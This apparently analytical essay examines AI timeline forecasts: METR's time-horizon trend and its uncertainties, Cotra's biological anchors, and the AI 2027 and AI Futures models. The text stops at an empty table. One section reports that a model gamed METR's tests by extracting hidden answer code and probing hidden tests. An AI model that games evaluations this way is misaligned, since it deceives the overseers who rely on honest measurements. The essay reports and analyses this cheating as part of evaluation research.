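| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
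| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the trend. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.4-fold in a year if it doubles every 207 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

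Neither start date is obviously right. A shorter record makes the slope less certain, as Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs showed. But if something changed in 2024, the older data come from a process that has ended. One possible change is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, that year.

The two lines soon gave different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. From there, the 207-day line reaches 16 hours in early November 2026, and the 89-day line reaches it in late April. METR added Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, on 8 May. The faster line was much closer in this out-of-sample test, but one model is little evidence.

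Ajeya Cotra made a real forecast at about the same time, before joining METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she recalls that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low.

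The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to how METR handles the human data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowance for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. An error that scales every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. Such an error could arise if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

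### From sixteen hours to a month

A full-time worker works about 167 hours a month. Going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The next table also shows the calculation for 80% success, starting from the horizon of about 4 hours that Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Mythos Preview.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
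|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 23 months |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5.4 | 16 months | 37 months |

If the trend continues from spring 2026, the 50% horizon would reach one work-month in early 2027 or early 2028. Requiring 80% success would delay that by six to fourteen months.

The starting point is also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used for these models, because only five of the 228 tasks are that long. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell how much further its ability extends. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a work-month. Lee therefore warned that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical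 artefact.

METR has tried to keep ahead of the models by adding longer tasks. Its January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated". In November METR published another update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

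### Does a constant chance of failure explain the horizon?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple mechanism in 2025. Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a human would take to do it. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

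This mechanism predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% one. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of length x, where

0.5^(x/h) = 0.8, and therefore x = 0.32h.

If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Measurements in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) give ratios of 0.22 for o3 and 0.18 for GPT-5, both earlier models. For Mythos Preview the ratio is at most about 0.25. The success rate therefore falls faster on short tasks, and more slowly on long ones, than a constant chance of failure implies.

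Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, describes a more flexible model. It divides a task into n steps, all of which the agent must do well enough. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, which can also be written as

chance of success = e^(−total surprisal).

The surprisal of a step is minus the logarithm of its chance of success, so a step that can't fail adds nothing to a task's total. Ududec assumes that the total over n steps grows roughly as n^α. In Ord's model α is 1, so every step adds the same amount. If α is below 1, later steps add less risk than earlier ones. The formula matches both of Opus 4.5's horizons when α is about 0.48. Opus 4.5 would then complete about 26% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under Ord's model.

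An α below 1 could mean that agents notice and correct mistakes during long tasks. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant chance of failure per minute within each half. Its 50% horizon for the whole set is then about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others of similar length, which suggests that such differences are large. Ord's mechanism might therefore hold for individual tasks even though it fails for the set as a whole.

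METR's curve doesn't explain why some groups of AI models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Ududec tested the new model on this pattern. The correlations between AI models disappeared, but similar correlations between tasks remained, so the new model is probably still incomplete.

The choice of mechanism hardly affects forecasts of the 50% horizon, but it greatly affects forecasts of reliability. All three curves in the table give Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

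| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Ududec's form, α = 0.48 | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| METR's curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and because a few faulty tasks could determine the result. Yet many businesses care about high reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says that a system that succeeds half the time is transformative for a researcher who checks its output, but that autonomous commercial use requires a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

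### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that the original paper acknowledged: a computer can score every task, none involves working with other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin adds that no model in the 2025 data succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Witkin also considers the sample of people used to time the tasks too small and unrepresentative, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

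METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It says that its human times correspond to a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge of a project, and that most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of open-source software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one widely used benchmark. But METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. If that also holds for real work, the lack of realism makes the forecast dates later, but the trend is still relevant.

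Data from AI companies now allow a more direct check. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates for similar models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because people who know a project work faster than METR's contractors, perhaps up to ten times as fast, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

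A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, which is a delay of 15 months if each doubling takes 89 days and almost three years if each takes 207. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, the benchmark trend also overstates the rate of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks, shown in the first two rows below. The other rows come from fitting a curve like METR's to each pair of rates, assuming the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

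| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's doubling times, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. These figures are rough, because each curve is based on two points and the 80% horizons lie far below both. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But the figures suggest that Naam is right about reliable performance, and that progress has been much faster on tasks where an occasional success is useful. In METR's data the two horizons have grown at about the same rate over the long run, so a forecaster who relied on that pattern would have missed the difference.

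Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. METR's November update added open-ended tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

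### When the model cheats

A horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

The resulting horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The two ends are about 4.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. METR considered none of the values reliable and judged from other evidence that the model was not far above the existing state of the art. How to treat cheating depends on what is being forecast. If the model finds the hidden answers, the run is no evidence that it could have done the work, but a forecaster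 interested in computer security might count it as a success of another kind.

### A second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It doesn't depend on measuring how long people take to do tasks, or on a single set of tasks. The highest score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and has grown by about 15 points a year since 2024.

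Naam reports that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months, which is between METR's two estimates. At that rate, the 80% horizon would take about 22 months to grow from 4 hours to a work-month. The index can also help when METR's tasks are too short. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of it to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate still extrapolates beyond the measured horizons, since the five-point rule comes from models that METR could test. Benchmarks also tend to favour problems that a computer can score, so both trends could misrepresent real work in the same way.

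The ECI and the time horizon describe much the same models, yet the ECI has risen along a nearly straight line while the time horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each extra unit represents the same improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Benchmarks may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Doubling the horizon from 5 minutes to 10 need not be the same gain in ability as doubling it from 5 days to 10.

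Lewis's argument is strong against claims that AI ability itself is growing exponentially. It is weaker against a forecast of when models will complete month-long tasks in METR's set, because such a forecast depends only on whether the measured trend continues. But predicting what those models could do for the economy or science requires evidence from outside the trend.

### Will the causes continue?

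METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons, but data from before a slowdown can't rule out that slowdown, as the history of processor speeds showed.

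One known cause of recent growth is reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If part of the growth came from companies shifting a larger share of their computing power to this training, that part can't continue once most of it is used that way.

The newest data suggest a change in the other direction. In November 2026 METR reported on eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Thezvi acknowledges that the public models alone could instead fit a single jump with Mythos Preview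 and no other change in pace, but thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the change.

These explanations imply different futures. If AI's help with research is the main cause, progress could keep accelerating as the models improve. If spending is the main cause, the faster pace will last only as long as spending keeps growing quickly. If there was a single jump, the old pace would resume from a higher level. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors.

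## How did a timeline built from many component estimates fare?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report got several of its components roughly right but badly underestimated how fast AI algorithms would improve. That error alone made its median date for transformative AI, about 2050, look ten to twenty years too late.

METR's trend relates AI ability directly to the date. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, asked instead when someone could afford to train a transformative model. She estimated how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much companies would spend on it.

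### How much computation?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP (single additions or multiplications) a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because AI designs seemed less efficient than brains. Based on the neural networks of the time, she estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

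Larger models need more training examples, so

training computation = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The seconds per example depend on how long it takes to tell whether the model is doing well. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but could take years for one that learns to manage long projects. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

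One reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) put the report's median at 22 trillion examples. With 32 seconds per example, the average in her short-horizon case, the formula gives

10^16 × 32 × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

With a year per example, the requirement is a million times larger.

Cotra compared this approach with three others:

| Reference point | Reasoning | Median requirement (FLOP) |
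|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain does about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32, and Cotra assumed that training would need 1,000 times more | 10^27 |
| Brain-sized network | The formula above, from short to long horizons | 10^31 to 10^38 |
| Human genome | The same formula with years per example, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes (750 million) | 10^33 |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

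She checked the cheaper possibilities against what companies had already achieved. If the lifetime estimate were right, a company could probably have trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, but several rich companies had not done so. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If the genome determined the number of parameters, a mouse-sized model that learned new games as quickly as people do would cost about $2 million to train, but nobody had made one.

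According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra gave these possibilities a combined weight of 90% and left the other 10% for the chance that they were all far too low.

### From computation to a date

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at Cotra's forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that transformative AI would take about 10^12 times as much, which implies 10^35 FLOP. Cotra thought a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the training would have cost about 10^18 dollars, roughly ten thousand times the world's annual output.

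The date therefore depended on growth rates. Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, that spending would rise quickly at first and then more slowly, and that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. She estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Alexander's earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives more of the distribution, with a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

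In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought AI able to do most AI research would be enough to count as transformative, because it could help develop everything else. She also thought that training on short tasks might suffice, and that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

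In 2022, however, DeepMind's Chinchilla study pushed the forecast later. It showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. Cotra had based her model's size on the brain, so the finding meant that her model needed more data, and therefore more computation, to train. One reader found it odd that a more efficient way to train AI should delay the forecast. A forecaster who had fixed the level of performance instead of the size would have moved the date earlier.

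### Objections to the method

In a dialogue published in December 2021, Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation does not determine when AI will arrive, because engineers and evolution use resources differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that AI should arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. As Alexander describes his position, Yudkowsky also expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that no steady trend in efficiency could represent. He therefore thought 2050 was too late, since either existing methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find better ones in the meantime.

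Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. He found her framework useful mainly for putting bounds on the date. In a summary on his blog, Cold Takes, he highlighted conclusions that depend on fewer of her estimates. He expected that AI models would probably reach the size of the human brain within about a decade, and that even very large training requirements would probably become affordable this century. These conclusions are a reasonable basis for taking the possibility of transformative AI this century seriously, but they give little support to any particular median date.

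The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, companies can eventually afford any amount of it, even as much as evolution used. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other main component.

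### Which inputs held?

Alexander found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, and had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She had left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which grew by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had forecast.

In the image-classifier paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so the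 measured trend, though real, did not carry over to the most advanced models.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. "Effective compute" means computation adjusted for better algorithms. Alexander reports that it was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year, but actually grew 10.7-fold. With algorithms improving 1.3-fold, the expected figure leaves about 2.8-fold growth in computation itself. Crossing twelve factors of ten from 2020 then takes

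12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years.

The table repeats this with different rates. Its last column assumes that spending stops growing in 2035, after which computation grows only because it gets cheaper.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Arrival at a constant rate | Arrival if spending stops growing in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6-fold | 2042 | 2051 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 4.7-fold | 2038 | 2041 |
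| Actual growth in computation only | 4.7-fold | 2038 | 2043 |
| Actual progress in algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 2033 | 2033 |
| Both actual rates | 10.7-fold | 2032 | 2032 |

Correcting the rate for algorithms alone brings the date forward by nine years in one column and eighteen in the last. The gap is larger in the last column because slow progress delays arrival until after the spending boom, when every further factor of ten takes longer. A tenfold error in the amount of computation a dollar bought in 2020 moves the date by less than two years at the expected constant rate, because it happens only once, while an error in a growth rate compounds every year.

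The calculation still doesn't test the requirement of 10^35 FLOP. Five years of data are enough to measure how fast computation and algorithms improved, but we can't measure how much training a transformative model needs until one exists. The choice of horizon also matters more than Alexander thinks. He says it hardly matters across twelve factors of ten, partly because the highest and lowest possibilities cancel out, but the range from 10^31 to 10^38 covers seven factors of ten, which take almost 13 years to cross at the expected rate and about 7 years at the actual one.

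A later recalculation also gives less support to a single source of error than Alexander suggests. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, revised a 2023 model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up AI research. Alexander attributes the new date of 2030 to better growth figures. Crox reports that those figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Much of the remaining change came from cutting the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, because Crox judged that 2024 AI systems could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He called this the more debatable of his two changes.

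### Do the errors cancel out?

Forecasters often break a question into parts in the hope that their errors will partly cancel. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* calculates that multiplying five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives a result that is wrong by a factor of 4.6, or by a factor of 32 if all five errors go the same way. Alexander says Cotra's smaller errors all went in the same direction as her large one.

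The same post argues that averaging several methods helps only if each is sound. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution estimate took place in nematodes (tiny worms), and the post contends that this dependence on worms should have made readers suspicious of the other estimates too. Alexander anticipates this objection, arguing that the most plausible case, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date by itself. That answers the concern that the evolution estimate distorted the median, but it doesn't show that the brain was a good guide.

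The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Alexander thinks the reasoning models of 2024 were too small a change to count. The reply cites an estimate that GPT-5 used only about two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. If that is right, some of the recent progress came from letting models work for longer on each problem, which Cotra's calculation did not include.

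Marius Hobbhahn, another critic Alexander quotes, objected that Cotra had entered single values for key rates instead of ranges. In the table above, letting the rate of algorithmic improvement range from 1.3-fold to threefold a year gives dates from 2033 to 2051. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her published range gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median Alexander now considers typical.

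### Did social pressure shape the answer?

Some readers doubt that the inputs produced the date. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the answer beforehand, without any intent to deceive. In the commenter's view, if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. The commenter noted that her later revision followed the general shift in opinion, and that she attributed the revision mainly to thinking and conversation rather than to events.

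Someone, evidently Alexander, replied that Hernandez and Brown's paper was the only study of its kind when Cotra wrote, so she had little freedom to choose a different number. He added that even rounding the paper's result up would have left the date too late. The table broadly supports him, since the paper's unadjusted rate gives 2038 or 2041. But the commenter answered that Cotra gave about five other reasons for an earlier date in her 2022 update, so she could have reached one without changing the figure for algorithms.

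Cotra described pressures in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to change her mind slowly. But most people around her expected AI soon, and almost all the criticism she heard was that her dates were too late. Social pressure is hard to test as an explanation, because it fits any forecast that agrees with the opinions around its author. Still, a model with many uncertain inputs makes such pressure harder to resist, since each judgement is another chance to move towards a comfortable answer.

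### A forecast with almost no mechanism

Davidson had avoided most of these inputs in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He treated the history of AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts to build AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Suppose that each year is one attempt and the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. After n failed years, the chance in the next year is

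1 / (300 + n).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 was about 4%. Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research and computation, which had grown much faster in recent decades. His central estimates were about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

This method also depends heavily on one uncertain number, the chance of success in the first year. If that was 1 in 100, the chance by 2036 is 9%, and if it was 1 in 1,000, the chance by 2036 is 1.5%. The version that counts years also cannot account for AI progress. It counts 2021 to 2025 only as five more failures, despite the advances in those years, and so lowers the chance for the following year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369.

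Cotra's more elaborate forecast was easier to correct. By 2022, nostalgebraist had questioned her source for the rate of algorithmic progress, and Hobbhahn had argued that the true rate was faster. She had published her spreadsheets, so anyone could enter a different rate and see how much the forecast date changed.

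## How much detail does a model of automated AI research need?

A model needs little detail to forecast when AI will take over AI research. A model with eight parameters gives a date within a few years of the date given by one with 33. The pace of progress afterwards is harder to forecast because it depends on how far research labour can replace computing power. The available data provide little evidence about this, and adding detail to the model doesn't help.

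### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model predicted when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend in time horizons at an 80% success rate, starting at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Later steps added time for the system to become cheap and subtracted time because AI would help with research.

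The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out in June 2025 that this second curve reaches infinity on a fixed date:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The starting horizon does not affect that date, and it has little effect on when the curve reaches any very long horizon. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach 1.5 months of work (250 hours), without accounting for AI's help with research.

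| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 seconds | 71 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because on such a curve doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable. If the horizon starts at 15 seconds and its doubling time is to be 4.5 months when it reaches 15 minutes, the first doubling must take 8.4 months, and growing from 15 seconds to 1.5 months of work takes 68 months. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the date still depends heavily on the 10% reduction, which the original model included without any uncertainty.

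Past data couldn't settle the choice of curve either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that each arguably fit the data, and their predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

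Two of the six, including one with Jurkovic's median values, reached a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon that spring was about 4 hours, so both now look much too fast. METR's original seven-month doubling time was too slow, since it implied a horizon of about one hour.

The forecasters preferred their other method, which began with RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research. They fitted an S-shaped curve to AI systems' scores to estimate when AI would match the best human, who they thought would score 1.5. They assumed the curve would level off at 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve had already almost reached it. The simulation used each forecaster's own estimate of the date instead of the fitted curve. The forecasters said the curve had informed those estimates, and they dropped this step from their next model.

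### An error and a defence

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI's help had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

The discrepancy came largely from a programming error. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 in 2025 and would multiply it by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two:

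√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Lifland had meant to apply this only to the part above 1, which is the part that AI adds:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

Fixing the error delayed the median by nine months. The forecasters also made other corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, these changes moved Lifland's median for the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

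titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory nor a good fit to past data. The forecasters replied that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone who starts law school is already assuming something about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's job, and without an explicit model that assumption is only an intuition.

The episode supports the forecasters on this point, because titotal could find the error only by examining a published model, but it gives less support to the model's dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a replacement that December. In it, Lifland recalled that his own median had been 2030, while the model's was December 2028. He had added time for whatever the model might have missed, and now thought his own date looked better.

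### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, called the AI Futures Model, divides the future of AI research into three stages.

Stage 1 ends with an "automated coder", which can do all of an AI company's coding. As before, the forecaster starts with METR's trend and chooses the horizon that such a system would need. But the horizon AI reaches now depends on effective compute instead of the date, so progress slows if the company's computing power or staff grow more slowly, and speeds up as AI does more of the research.

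Stage 2 ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human's research taste (skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results). Automated coding speeds up this stage, but only until the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

In stage 3, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. Better taste yields more progress from each experiment, but each further improvement requires more research than the last. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without extra computing power. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, although doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

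If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 19 months at the old model's rate and 13 years at the new one's. The new model's full forecasts are less extreme because they also include growth in computing power.

### Where did the extra years come from?

With median parameter values and superexponential growth, the AI 2027 time horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicts one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows, using Lifland's parameters.

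| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments now included | 1 year |

The difference is a little over three years if the old method assumes exponential growth, which is why the forecasters describe the shift as three to five years. Only about 0.6 years of the delay comes from new evidence that 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected.

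About two of the five years came from changes to the model's input values, and about three from changes to which causes it includes and how they combine. For example, the old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In a research production function, the improvement rate doubles at first and then falls back, because the easier discoveries run out sooner.

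Simulations usually cover uncertainty about a model's parameters but not about its equations. A program draws thousands of sets of parameter values and calculates a date from each, using the same equations every time. The old model by definition gave a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before its median date, and the new model gives a 9% chance.

The shape of the time horizon curve is still a large source of uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, found that his model's median date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034 if he assumed that horizons grew exponentially, or to 2030 if he also assumed that they doubled every four months.

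The forecasters favour a superexponential curve because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense, because taken literally it would mean a task that would take a person infinite time. The forecasters had acknowledged in the AI 2027 write-up that horizons might never become infinite, since even people succeed less often on longer tasks. The forecasters' argument shows at most that horizon growth must speed up eventually, not that it is already doing so. Lifland guessed that the speed-up would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, but the formula applies it from the first doubling.

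### Eight parameters instead of 33

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, who had helped to create the time horizon measure, described a much smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has eight. It consists of three equations:

S′ = R × S^(1−β)

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f/(1 − f) = (CS/E)^v

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it is rising. R is research output, L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them. The first equation is a research production function, in which β measures how quickly research gets harder.

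In the second equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same staff can put ten times as much labour into each remaining task. The third equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do, which approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa left out time horizons because he thought they were too poorly defined to determine the shape of the curve. He says that parameter alone could move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He also left out superexponential growth and didn't treat research taste as a separate skill.

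The model starts in January 2026, when Kwa assumes AI could do 25–50% of research tasks. Software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. The note gives the median date at which AI can do 99% of the tasks as late 2032 in one passage and mid-2032 in another.

A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. If we assume that AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026 and that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), the third equation alone gives the date. The table uses the lowest, middle and highest values that Kwa allows for 1/v, which measures how slowly extra effective compute turns into automation.

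| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
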